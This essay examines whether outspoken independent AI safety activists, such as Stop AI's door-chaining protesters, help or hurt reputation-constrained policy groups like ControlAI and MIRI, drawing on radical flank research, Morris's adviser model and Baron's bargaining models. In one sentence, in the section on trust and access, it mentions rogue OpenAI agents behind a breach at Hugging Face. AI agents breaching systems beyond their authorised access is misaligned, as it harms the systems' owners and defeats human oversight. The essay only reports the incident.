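# Reputation-constrained and independent actors in AI safety advocacy: whether they help or hurt each other

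## Who in AI safety advocacy has to guard a reputation, and who does not?

AI safety advocates try to get governments, companies and the public to act on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, which range from criminal misuse to the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Some write policy papers, brief legislators or test models for the companies that build them, and they need officials and companies to keep trusting them. Others march, publish accusations or block doors, and have little of that trust to lose. Advocates disagree about whether the outspoken people help the careful ones or undermine their work. Campaigners for civil rights, the environment and public health had the same dispute long before them.

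Democracy Now!'s 2026 broadcast *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* featured one advocate who does not have to guard a reputation and one who does. The first, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired engineering teacher, spoke from San Francisco County Jail, where she was serving a two-week sentence. In February 2025, she and other members of Stop AI had chained and locked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters they could continue from the public sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused to move. The other guest was Connor Leahy, US executive director of ControlAI, a non-profit whose staff brief lawmakers.

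Kaufmyn and Leahy want much the same thing. Kaufmyn wants the race to build ever more powerful systems stopped. Leahy wants governments to "criminalize the creation of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outcompete humans at every task, just as they forbid a private company to build a nuclear bomb. But if members of Congress decide that Leahy is a crank, or a friend of people who chain doors, he loses his meetings with them, whereas Kaufmyn has none to lose. Does her sit-in make it easier or harder for him to be heard, and is AI safety better off with both of them than with Leahy alone?

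### The terms

A *reputation-constrained actor* is a person or organisation that limits what it says or does to keep the trust of officials, companies or funders, because its influence depends on that trust. An *independent actor* loses little when those people disapprove of it. Many constrained actors are *policy-facing organisations*, which work mainly by advising, briefing or negotiating with officials and companies.

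A movement's *radical flank* is the part that an audience sees as more extreme than the rest, in its aims, its tactics or both. A *moderate* is a group in the same movement that the audience sees as less extreme. Both terms describe how the audience sees a group, not whether the group is right. Jo Freeman introduced "radical flank" in a 1975 book on the women's movement, for the revolutionary groups that could make other feminist organisations look respectable by comparison. In a 1984 study, Herbert Haines, who coined "radical flank effect", examined how black radicalism affected the funding of moderate civil rights organisations and found that their income rose.

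A *radical flank effect* is a change in moderates' support, funding or influence caused by a radical flank. It is positive if moderates gain and negative if they lose. Freeman's respectable feminists benefited from *contrast*, in which moderates look more reasonable beside radicals. The opposite is *assimilation*, in which the audience judges moderates guilty by association. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Anton Leicht warning of assimilation: a popular movement would tie reasonable organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Radicals can also raise an issue's *salience*, which is how much attention the public and officials give it, whatever they think of it.

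Moderates who fear assimilation can use *disavowal*, a public statement that they reject another group's aims or methods. PauseAI, a protest group that forbids lawbreaking, did this in late 2025 after Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner hit a colleague and disappeared. PauseAI said it "has no affiliation with him or his organization" (Morgan, 2026).

Extreme aims and extreme methods need separate names because people often confuse them. A *radical agenda* is an extreme aim, such as a ban, and *radical tactics* are extreme methods, such as a blockade. Leahy has a radical agenda but does not use radical tactics.

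### Four kinds of advocate

An advocate can be constrained by reputation without being moderate. Leahy depends on his standing in Congress, yet he asks its members to outlaw something that, by his account, most of those he talks to have never heard about. When constraint and moderation are treated separately, there are four kinds of advocate, who differ in who pays them and what they have to lose.

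Policy institutes and evaluators are mostly constrained and moderate. Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited technical staff from the leading companies to do this. Taxpayers fund it, ministers decide its future, and its staff can test little before release unless companies provide their models. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may have more trouble getting its next model.

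Institutes outside government depend largely on philanthropy. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which was set up to persuade Congress to pass strong safety legislation, appealed for public donations after failing to get money from the field's traditional donors. Without donations, he wrote, the group would have to shut down after 30 days, which would damage its relationships with Congress and make things harder for whoever came next. Donors turn groups down for many reasons, and offence may not have been one of them here, but any director who read the appeal could see how soon a group might close after funders refuse it.

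An organisation can pursue a radical agenda through conventional tactics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California spent about its first two decades on technical research, then turned to warning about AI. Its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. MIRI (2025) wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and its staff work towards this by drafting a treaty, answering government consultations and briefing policymakers. Its chief executive has testified before a Canadian House of Commons committee.

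Donors fund MIRI's work. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million in reserve, somewhat more than the $8 million it projected spending in 2026. Reserves of that size let an organisation say that everyone will die, but MIRI still depends on donors. Its fundraiser that winter aimed for $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million from donors, enough to unlock a $1.6 million matching grant but far short of the target. Its staff had written beforehand that they did not know how many past funders would support the new work.

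ControlAI also seeks a prohibition on superintelligence, and says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. Its *2025 Impact report* describes these meetings as informing lawmakers "without mincing words". ControlAI is more restrained about party politics. In the United States it is strictly non-partisan, as it has to be for members of both parties to meet with it.

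ControlAI also shows some restraint in what it asks for. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment of its British campaign, credits roughly three full-time advisers with getting 125 politicians from across the parties to sign a statement in sixteen months. The statement recognises the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is much milder than a prohibition. The signatures are therefore stronger evidence that politicians will listen to a group with a radical aim than that they share that aim.

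PauseAI is nearer the edge of this category because it relies on volunteers and holds protests. It wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. According to its published values, members are "free to say what we believe" because they have no stake in an AI company, but must be "extra careful to not look crazy" because others often dismiss their concerns as crazy. Protesters who sign its code of conduct promise to obey the law, cooperate with the police and avoid acts or statements that might undermine the movement's reputation. The American branch also has institutional money. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000 from that institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. PauseAI has to persuade ordinary people first and politicians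 through them, and a riot would lose it the support of both.

Former employees, watchdogs and independent analysts can be moderate in manner and still hard to silence. Someone who has left an AI company no longer has a manager there to please. Steven Adler led OpenAI's evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and now says that AI companies "aren't taking your safety seriously enough". He needs lawmakers, journalists and readers to believe that he knows his subject, so a factual mistake would hurt him more than a company's anger, although he might lose future work in the industry if he angers a company. Watchdogs are in much the same position, since checking whether companies keep their promises will often annoy them. Adler is only loosely a moderate, since his words appear on ControlAI's website as an endorsement of its campaign. The website also carries an endorsement from Dan Hendrycks, director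 of the Center for AI Safety, whom ControlAI lists as an adviser to two AI companies, xAI and Scale.

Analysts are independent only as far as their funding allows. *Our funding*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, lists about $47.8 million in grants since June 2022 from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, including about $22.7 million in October 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor to AI safety work, gave $451,000 that same month. Epoch's researchers risk little by contradicting a minister or a chief executive, but they could not easily replace Coefficient Giving. A funder may, however, be paying for findings that nobody welcomes, in which case the dependence does less harm than the figures suggest.

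The remaining advocates break the law on purpose. Stop AI describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation and wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, AI that is smarter than humans. Two of its founders, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and started Stop AI because PauseAI does not allow the direct action they wanted to use. Police have arrested several members since 2024, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, and Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. Others have also used direct action. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before being removed.

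Stop AI has some funds of its own but relies chiefly on people willing to face arrest. Its audience is the general public, including jurors, and members welcomed their trial as a chance to put the extinction threat before "a jury of normal people". Funders and committee chairs can add little to the penalties that individual members already face for giving offence, such as a criminal record, a jail term or, in Kaufmyn's case, an order to stay 20 yards away from OpenAI's offices.

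| | Loses much if officials, companies or funders disapprove | Loses little |
|---|---|---|
| **Usually seen as moderate** | UK AI Security Institute; Center for AI Policy | Former employees such as Steven Adler; watchdogs; Epoch AI, except towards its main funder |
| **Usually seen as radical** | MIRI and ControlAI; PauseAI, near the border (radical agenda, conventional tactics) | Stop AI; the students in OpenAI's Washington office (radical tactics) |

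The columns mark differences of degree. Even Stop AI manages its reputation, though with possible recruits instead of legislators. After electing a new leader in the autumn of 2025, the group began to talk less about extinction alone and more about surveillance, weapons and jobs. "We don't want the message to be all doom," Kaufmyn told Morgan.

### Why AI safety began on the inside

Campaigners play the *inside game* when they seek change by working within institutions, and the *outside game* when they put public pressure on them. AI safety advocates began with the inside game, taking jobs on the safety teams of AI companies, in government and at think tanks.

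Early advocates had good reasons to approach researchers and officials rather than the public. Until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most people regarded talk of an AI catastrophe as science fiction and would have been hard to mobilise, while a few researchers and officials would listen. Most early advocates also had technical skills and tastes. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has said that those who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Early advocates also worried about being taken seriously, so they were cautious about anything that looked like a campaign.

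Transformer credits this approach with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the British institute and the similar bodies that followed it abroad, and the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Safety researchers inside the companies also won computing power for their own work. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act. Meanwhile, investors and technology executives had put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a network of political committees, to oppose candidates who did not share their agenda. Inside advocates had no comparable sum and no bloc of voters. Some activists also complained that companies could use their safety staff as cover while building more powerful systems at full speed.

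MIRI turned to the public and PauseAI grew during this period, but neither group has given up on institutions. In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the speakers included Brando Benifei, a principal architect of the AI Act. The more closely a group works with an institution, the more it has to lose there, so PauseAI now has to care what members of parliament think of its next march. ControlAI has moved in the other direction, from briefings towards public pressure, and has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives.

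### Radical to whom?

Groups also change category without doing anything, because opinion changes. People who believed that AI might kill everyone were once considered eccentric. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and after that the belief alone was hardly enough to make anyone seem radical.

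Demands for a ban may be going the same way. In October 2025 hundreds of public figures, including Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported. The organisers also published a US poll, described in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. In it, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. The institute campaigns for this result, and "not until it is safe" is easier to agree to than "never". Even so, a demand that seems extreme to an AI company's board may seem like common sense to most voters, so an advocate who has to persuade both can't be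 classed simply as a moderate or a radical. Kaufmyn's tactics, by contrast, would still be radical if her agenda became mainstream, because a locked door offends people who agree with her about AI.

Advances in technology can push a group the other way. In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty for all UN member states that would allow training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety could be guaranteed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and every leading model on sale today is much more powerful. The industry would therefore have to give up far more under the same treaty now than when PauseAI proposed it.

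## What does guarding a reputation gain a policy organisation, and what does it cost?

Officials and companies give trusted organisations things they refuse to others, such as meetings. ControlAI had to get meetings with British politicians before it could ask any of them to sign its statement. Trust can also let an organisation see a bill before it is published. Some safety advocates helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies file annual safety reports but that the governor vetoed in 2024. Once legislators have published a bill, an outsider can usually do little more than support it, oppose it or ask for amendments.

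Advocates need information that companies hold, and trust helps them get it. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on cheap safety measures for AI companies to adopt, investigated the rogue OpenAI agents behind a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anyone investigating such an incident wants records and staff interviews, and the company can withhold both. Trust also brings money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

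The losses are harder to see, because they are mostly things that people do not say or ask for. Nate Soares of MIRI gives an example in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds about AI. Their boldest remarks were along the lines that future systems might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

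People who hide how worried they are also tend to ask for less, since asking for drastic measures would reveal their worry. They also react slowly, because a group that has to consider how a senator, a company and a donor will each take a statement will comment on the news later than a group with nobody to consult. Even Soares kept a version of his essay in a drafts folder for years before publishing it.

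### Why an honest adviser may withhold a true warning

An adviser can have a sound reason to keep quiet even if she cares only about good policy. In *Political Correctness*, the economist Stephen Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist who is not racist and has concluded that affirmative action is a bad remedy for racism. If she tells a policymaker so, he will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong, only to keep her influence over later ones.

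In Morris's model, an adviser knows something that a decision maker does not. She may be good, meaning she wants exactly what he wants, or biased, meaning she pushes in the same direction whatever she knows. He cannot tell which she is. Economists call her statement cheap talk because she can say anything without direct penalty and he cannot check what she saw. She advises him twice, on a different question each time. In the second round the good adviser has no future influence to protect, so she tells the truth, but how far he believes her depends on the reputation she brings from the first.

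A simple example with AI advisers shows the problem. Suppose that 30% of advisers always warn of grave danger. The other 70% are honest and warn only when the risk is high, which is 20% of the time. On average, then, 44 advisers in every 100 give a warning: all 30 of the biased ones and 14 of the honest ones. A legislator who hears a warning should revise the probability that the adviser is biased as follows:

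P(biased | warning) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.44 ≈ 68%

The warning is still useful, because it raises the legislator's estimate of the chance of high risk from 20% to 45% (0.20/0.44). But it also more than doubles the legislator's suspicion that the adviser is biased. Silence would have removed that suspicion, since only honest advisers are ever silent in this example.

Now suppose the legislator returns next year with a separate question, before anyone knows whether the first warning was justified. If the adviser warned him last time, a second warning will raise his estimate of the risk only from 20% to 27%. If she kept quiet, he will fully believe a warning now. An adviser who thinks next year's bill matters much more than this year's can therefore do more good by saying nothing this year, even when she knows the risk is high.

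The trouble is that the legislator can work this out too. If he expects honest advisers to hold back, he will draw different conclusions from both warnings and silence:

| Honest advisers who warn when risk is high | Suspicion of bias after a warning | Estimated chance of high risk after a warning | Estimated chance of high risk after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68% | 45% | 0% |
| Half | 81% | 35% | 11% |
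| None | 100% | 20% | 20% |

In the top row, silence is good news, because an honest adviser would have warned of any danger. In the bottom row, the legislator learns nothing from either silence or a warning. Morris proves that advice must become uninformative in this way if the later decision matters enough compared with the present one. He notes that this is certain only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, which limits the harm. That is less reassuring for AI policy, where an adviser can believe every year that the decisive vote is still to come.

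Being right restores an adviser's reputation, at best, to where it started. If the legislator in the example later learns that the risk was high, his suspicion drops back to 30%, since every adviser would have warned him. Morris, however, assumes that honest advisers sometimes misread the evidence. If they recognise a high risk only three times in four, while biased advisers warn every time, a warning that proves correct still raises the suspicion of bias from 30% to 36%. An adviser who warns of human extinction also cannot expect events to prove her right in time to restore her reputation.

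Legislators can still benefit from paying attention to reputations. Biased advisers who want to be heard again will sometimes hold back a false alarm, which makes their advice more informative. Morris calls this the discipline effect. Legislators also gradually learn whom to trust, which he calls the sorting effect. Either effect can outweigh the loss of honest warnings.

Legislators may also suspect an adviser of the opposite bias, working for the AI companies. Morris finds that honest advisers can tell the truth when the two suspicions are equally strong and the only possible statements are "danger" and "no danger". When advisers have more than two options, their statements cluster in the middle. An annual reporting requirement is a fair example of a proposal that would not make an adviser look like an alarmist or a lobbyist.

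### When an independent voice helps

Like Morris's adviser in the last round, an independent actor has no later meeting to protect, so an honest one will give the warning. But the legislator still has to believe it. If he thinks 90% of protesters would warn him whatever the evidence, a protester's warning raises his estimate of the risk only from 20% to 22%, and he can reasonably ignore it.

Sincerity does not solve this problem. Wynd Kaufmyn showed that she meant what she said about OpenAI by going to jail, but Morris points out that the biased adviser in his model need not be dishonest either. Such an adviser could share all the decision maker's aims and be certain in advance that the danger is real. A legislator who hears from someone like that learns how strongly she feels, but nothing new about the risk.

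Evidence that the listener can check solves this problem. Morris notes that if advisers can prove afterwards what they saw, concern for their reputation makes them tell the truth instead of hiding it. A former employee with documents is therefore more useful to a legislator than one with only an opinion. An independent analyst who sometimes reports that a danger is smaller than people feared also has an advantage over a campaigner who never does, because her warnings depend on what she finds. The problem is also smaller if the honest adviser likes telling the truth for its own sake, even when nobody believes her. Such people may be more common among those who have already given up their access.

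### The dispute over candour

AI safety advocates have mostly debated this as a question of honesty. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour began the debate in October 2023 with *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people who privately wanted to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence but thought this was politically impossible, and so campaigned for something milder without saying they wanted a halt. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leads others to believe something false, and said it was for personal gain because its purpose is influence.

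Leahy and Alfour also thought it was bad strategy. Many safety researchers had publicly backed responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to meet certain safety conditions as its models grow more powerful. As a result, they wrote, people had often told them that most of the field did not want an immediate halt. The table above supports this part of their complaint. Each honest adviser who goes quiet makes those who still warn look more biased, so her discretion harms them too.

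The best reply came from a reader of the essay, who objected to the word "lying". The reader argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, and is dishonest only if she hides her preference for $20. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour called the argument that omissions are not lies disappointing. But the reader's distinction is useful, and Leahy's own organisation, ControlAI, now relies on it when it asks British politicians for less than the prohibition it openly wants.

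Leahy and Alfour's charge also depends on what the silent people believe, because some who sound evasive may really disagree. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one participant who put the risk nearer 25% than 90% said he could not honestly say "this should stop" without saying how, because some ways of stopping would make matters worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists insisting that the Shah's regime should stop. He wrote that they were right in a sense, but so much depended on how it stopped that theirs was a poor argument to spread.

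Soares makes a more practical case for courage, by which he means naming the real problem in plain words. An advocate can do this politely and while working with a senator on other things. His main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, and those who praised it in private would not do so in public. This suggests that bluntness works better in a private meeting than in a press release, at least with elected officials.

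Soares also thinks that caution reduces the credibility it is meant to protect. An adviser who talks to a member of Congress only about biological weapons, then returns a year later to say that everyone may die, will have to explain why she didn't say so earlier. A real legislator may also notice that an adviser's proposals are oddly modest given her published views, whereas in Morris's model silence always makes an adviser look good.

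The two sides disagree about what the veto of SB 1047 shows. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI rules as a burden on an ordinary industry, as though nobody had told them about the risk of extinction. He admits that the veto fits both accounts.

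Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, gave the strongest answer in the discussion that followed. He wrote that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and that he could not see who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares had no firm view on whether a blunter bill would have passed, but recalled expecting a lower chance of passage and a better public debate. They disagree more about why officials have since become more willing to listen. Shlegeris attributes the change almost entirely to more capable AI. Soares gives much of the credit to people who spoke bluntly, and recalls that political staffers were already receptive in the summer of 2023. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out by then, so Soares's recollection fits both explanations equally well.

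Two months after Soares's essay, Shlegeris described a different advantage of the inside game in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025). He argues that working as a moderate, by which he means trying to get AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures, improves a person's own thinking. The company staff he talks to know the subject, notice when he is bluffing and sometimes change his mind. He makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. Campaigners for radical change have to hold the attention of people who know little about AI, and in his experience many become careless about the details. He accepts that moderates can grow too friendly towards the companies, and thinks the risk is greater for those who work inside them.

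Yudkowsky replied that moderates are selected for holding beliefs that sound moderate. He cited a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that used comparisons with biology to forecast AI progress and gave 2050 as its median date for transformative AI. That date looks very late now, but other participants pointed out that the report had allowed a wide range of dates, and one bad forecast is weak evidence about moderates in general. A reader made a better objection, comparing Shlegeris to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is good there. It is easier to work out how to get a company to spend slightly more on safety than how to change the way the world governs AI, and people usually reason better about easier questions. A defender of Shlegeris conceded about half of this, but answered that both camps also need to know some of the same things, such as how fast AI will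 advance.

Shlegeris's argument is strongest when Morris's condition about evidence holds. An engineer at an AI company can test much of what Shlegeris says, so Shlegeris protects his reputation by being right. A legislator usually can't test what an adviser says, so the adviser protects her reputation by not seeming biased. Concern for reputation can therefore make people more accurate when their audience can check their claims, but less candid when it can't.

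### Limits that come from funders

Advocates also guard their reputations on behalf of the people who pay them. The clearest case in AI safety began in June 2024 with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It distributed most of its money on the advice of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, announced in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) that the foundation was leaving a handful of smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and would not by default enter new ones soon. For example, he said the foundation would not fund research on whether digital minds might deserve moral concern. He also warned that the field's heavy reliance on one donor was a structural risk.

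People disagree about the reasons. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure had lost some of its funding, blamed Moskovitz's concern for his reputation. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claimed that a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with the donor to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Writing below the announcement, Moskovitz gave a broader explanation. He said that every area he funded took up his attention and caused him stress as well as costing money, and that he was not convinced enough about some of them to continue funding them. He accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce.

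A withdrawal of under 5% can affect much more than 5% of what grantees do. Berger's post did not list all the areas concerned, so readers tried to piece the list together in the comments. A group that does not know a donor's limits is safest staying well inside them, so its staff may drop a plan the donor would have gladly funded, and the donor never hears of it. Donors' preferences also mattered to moderate civil rights groups. A shared donor can also lead outsiders to blame one group for what another does.

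Good Ventures has since reversed part of the decision. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that the foundation would again consider work on digital minds, and would look case by case at a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects and a few smaller areas. Open Philanthropy then changed its name to Coefficient Giving, partly to show that it now works for many donors. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of that, more than double the previous year's amount, but roughly four-fifths still came from Good Ventures, which is one couple's foundation.

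Coefficient Giving does not seem timid in its current programme. *Project Tailwind*, which it launched in 2026, invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems that nobody else has taken up, and its grant to Redwood supports people who investigate a leading AI company. But neither shows how Coefficient would treat a group that embarrassed it in Congress.

A newer constraint comes from donors' financial stake in AI companies. Stan reports that the next wave of safety funding depends on these companies' stock market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, counts employees of the leading companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the funders exposed to AI share prices, and suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, are also heavily exposed. Anthropic has since gone public. A group that campaigns to halt frontier development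 is therefore asking for a policy that could shrink the fortunes it hopes will fund it. Its donors may not mind, but a director who remembers 2024 might soften the proposal without asking them.

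## How can an outspoken group help or harm a moderate one?

A group that no official listens to can still change how officials treat the groups they do listen to. It can do this in five main ways, each of which can help or harm those groups. Some depend on how the public reacts, while others affect only officials or companies.

| Mechanism | Whose reaction matters | Does it need public opinion? |
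|---|---|---|
| Contrast or assimilation | Anyone who compares the groups | No, one official is enough |
| Bargaining threat | A company or regulator that can make a deal | Only if the threat depends on voters or customers |
| Salience | The press and the public, then officials | Yes |
| Saying first what others cannot yet say | Officials, experts and other advocates | No |
| Repression or counter-mobilisation | Authorities and the industry | Not to do harm, but moderates need public sympathy to gain from it |

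### Contrast and assimilation

A law requiring safety tests may look like a sensible middle position next to a demand to stop all frontier development, unless legislators think the same people are behind both. Researchers have produced this contrast effect in experiments, but real audiences differ in how much they know and what they want to believe.

Companies often know advocacy groups well enough to tell them apart. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) describes a survey in which GreenBiz, a business publisher, asked companies to rate environmental groups. Based on the ratings, GreenBiz placed the Environmental Defense Fund among the "trusted partners" and the Rainforest Action Network, which runs aggressive campaigns against business, among "the uninvited", even though the Rainforest Action Network scored about average for credibility. An AI company's policy staff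 could probably distinguish ControlAI from Stop AI just as easily, but a voter who sees ten seconds of a protest on the news probably couldn't. Assimilation is therefore a greater danger with audiences that know little about the groups.

Some people can tell radical and moderate groups apart but have reasons to treat them as one. *The Radical Flank Revisited*, a study of opposition to American hydropower plants, gives an example from the anti-abortion movement. After radicals burned down clinics, politicians used the violence to discredit the whole movement, including its moderate groups. An opponent of AI regulation could likewise use a single assault by a radical to discredit even a policy institute that had chosen its words carefully.

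Radical aims seem to carry less of this risk than radical tactics. The sociologist Deana Rohlinger found that moderate anti-abortion organisations could benefit from other groups' extreme rhetoric, but had to distance themselves once those groups used violence. Chenoweth and Schock cite her research in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*

Moderates can benefit from having radicals to distance themselves from. In the Texas women's movement, according to another study that Chenoweth and Schock cite, moderates won opportunities with political elites by publicly separating themselves from radicals. Timing may matter too. *Waves of Contention*, a study of relations between radical, moderate and conservative organisations, found that moderates gained from keeping their distance after a movement had peaked or won concessions, provided the state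 was not repressing it.

### What a threat is worth to a moderate

A company may prefer a deal with moderates to a fight with someone else, even if it doesn't find the moderates reasonable. The economist David Baron has built several models of this kind of bargaining. In *Private Politics* (2003), he used that term for conflicts that people settle without lawmakers or courts, as when activists press a company to change its practices.

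*The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) models two kinds of activist. A confrontational activist demands that a firm change and threatens it with a damaging campaign. A cooperative activist offers expertise or an endorsement. The more firms fear the campaign, the harder they compete to work with the cooperative activist, so she benefits from the confrontational activist's threat and has a reason to help pay for it.

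Baron and colleagues later put numbers on this and ran an online experiment. In their version, two firms track internet users for advertisers. PrivacyPlus, a cooperative group, can give only one of them an endorsement, worth $20. Stryker, a confrontational group, will do $30 of damage to the firm that isn't endorsed. Each firm offers PrivacyPlus a level of privacy protection, measured by the revenue the firm would lose.

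A firm that offers x and wins the endorsement ends up with 20 − x. The other firm ends up with −30. Winning is therefore worth any offer that satisfies:

20 − x ≥ −30, so x ≤ 50

Competition pushes both offers up to $50. Without Stryker they would stop at $20, so PrivacyPlus owes $30 of its success to a group it may not like. If PrivacyPlus gave Stryker $10, Stryker could do $45 of damage and the offers would rise to $65. A second $10 would add only $7 to the damage, so it wouldn't be worthwhile for PrivacyPlus alone. But Stryker's target would also have to concede $7 more, so a donor who cares about total privacy would fund both gifts.

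The experiment produced 837 usable responses from people who each played one role. Of those who ran PrivacyPlus, 32% gave Stryker nothing, half gave $10 and 17% gave $20. Baron and colleagues conclude that those who gave nothing had not noticed how much they depended on Stryker, though some may have disliked paying for an attack. Players who ran firms offered more as the threat grew, but this is weak evidence for the model because the researchers excluded anyone who lowered an offer when the damage increased.

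The players' favouritism towards the firm that already had a basic privacy policy is more informative. PrivacyPlus players chose between random offers that were equally generous on average, and 69% picked that firm. Stryker players who could set separate budgets spent about $12 on attacking it and about $21 on attacking its rival. Players who ran the favoured firm also offered slightly less than those who ran the other. An AI company with a reputation for caution might face milder protests and concede less to moderates, even if its models were just as dangerous as a competitor's.

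### A bargaining example

In this model, the firm that PrivacyPlus chooses is safe from Stryker, and neither firm thinks worse of PrivacyPlus because of what Stryker does. AI safety groups can't count on either condition, so the example below drops both. Its figures are illustrative, but the tobacco negotiations of the 1990s are a real case of this kind of bargaining.

If an AI company believes that, without a deal, it faces a 20% chance of a safety rule that would cost it $50 million, its expected loss is 0.20 × $50 million = $10 million. It would therefore concede up to $10 million in a deal with a moderate group that removed the risk, perhaps by paying for outside tests of its models.

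Independent campaigners then begin to demand a ban. The company thinks a ban has a 10% chance of happening and would cost it 100, which adds 0.10 × 100 = 10 to its expected loss without a deal, bringing that loss to 20. A deal with the moderates would satisfy some supporters of the ban, removing half of the new threat and leaving an expected loss of 5. The company will therefore concede up to 20 − 5 = 15, and the moderates are better off without having done anything.

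But suppose legislators start to confuse the moderates with the campaigners, and the chance of the safety rule falls to 5%. The rule then adds 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 to the cost of having no deal. The ban adds 10, for a total of 12.5, of which 5 would remain after a deal. The company will concede at most 7.5, less than if the campaigners had never appeared.

| Situation | Expected loss without a deal | Expected loss after a deal | Most the company will concede |
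|---|---|---|---|
| No independent campaigners | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Campaigners appear; a deal halves the threat of a ban | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Campaigners appear; a deal does not affect the threat | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A deal halves the threat, but moderates lose standing | 12.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

The moderates gain only under three conditions. First, the company has to find the threat credible. If it sees no chance of a ban, the demand for one gives it no more reason to accept a deal, however loudly people make it. Only governments can impose a ban, so the company will judge the threat by what legislators and their voters think. Campaigners who can hurt the company directly, for example by putting off customers or recruits, do not need most of the public on their side.

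A deal also has to reduce the threat, or the company will be worse off than before and have no reason to concede more. Real deals often leave some critics unsatisfied. After Walmart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005, Baron and colleagues suggest, some environmental activists may have backed off because of the partnership, but activists supported by unions kept targeting the company for its hostility to organised labour. A deal can also create new critics. Shelef points out in *Democratic Inclusion and Religious Nationalists in Israel* that when a group moderates, hardliners can move into the political space it has left.

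Finally, the moderates have to keep their standing, though they can lose some of it. With these figures, they are still better off as long as the chance of the safety rule stays above 10%, half of what it was at the start.

The example measures concessions by what they cost the company, but an expensive concession may do little for safety. To get their 15, the moderates give up a 20% chance of a safety rule and halve the chance of a ban. Campaigners who believe that only a ban would prevent a disaster will think this is a terrible trade, and may try to wreck the deal.

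### Bargaining with regulators

Officials with enough discretion can also settle with moderates to end radical opposition. *The Radical Flank Revisited* covers 778 applications for hydropower licences between 1987 and 2019, and counts formal objections as moderate opposition and protests as radical. Facing both tactics made approval take 90% longer in states where regulators had a lot of discretion over how to apply the law, a delay of about four years for an average application, but applications that faced both went through 33% faster in states where regulators had little discretion.

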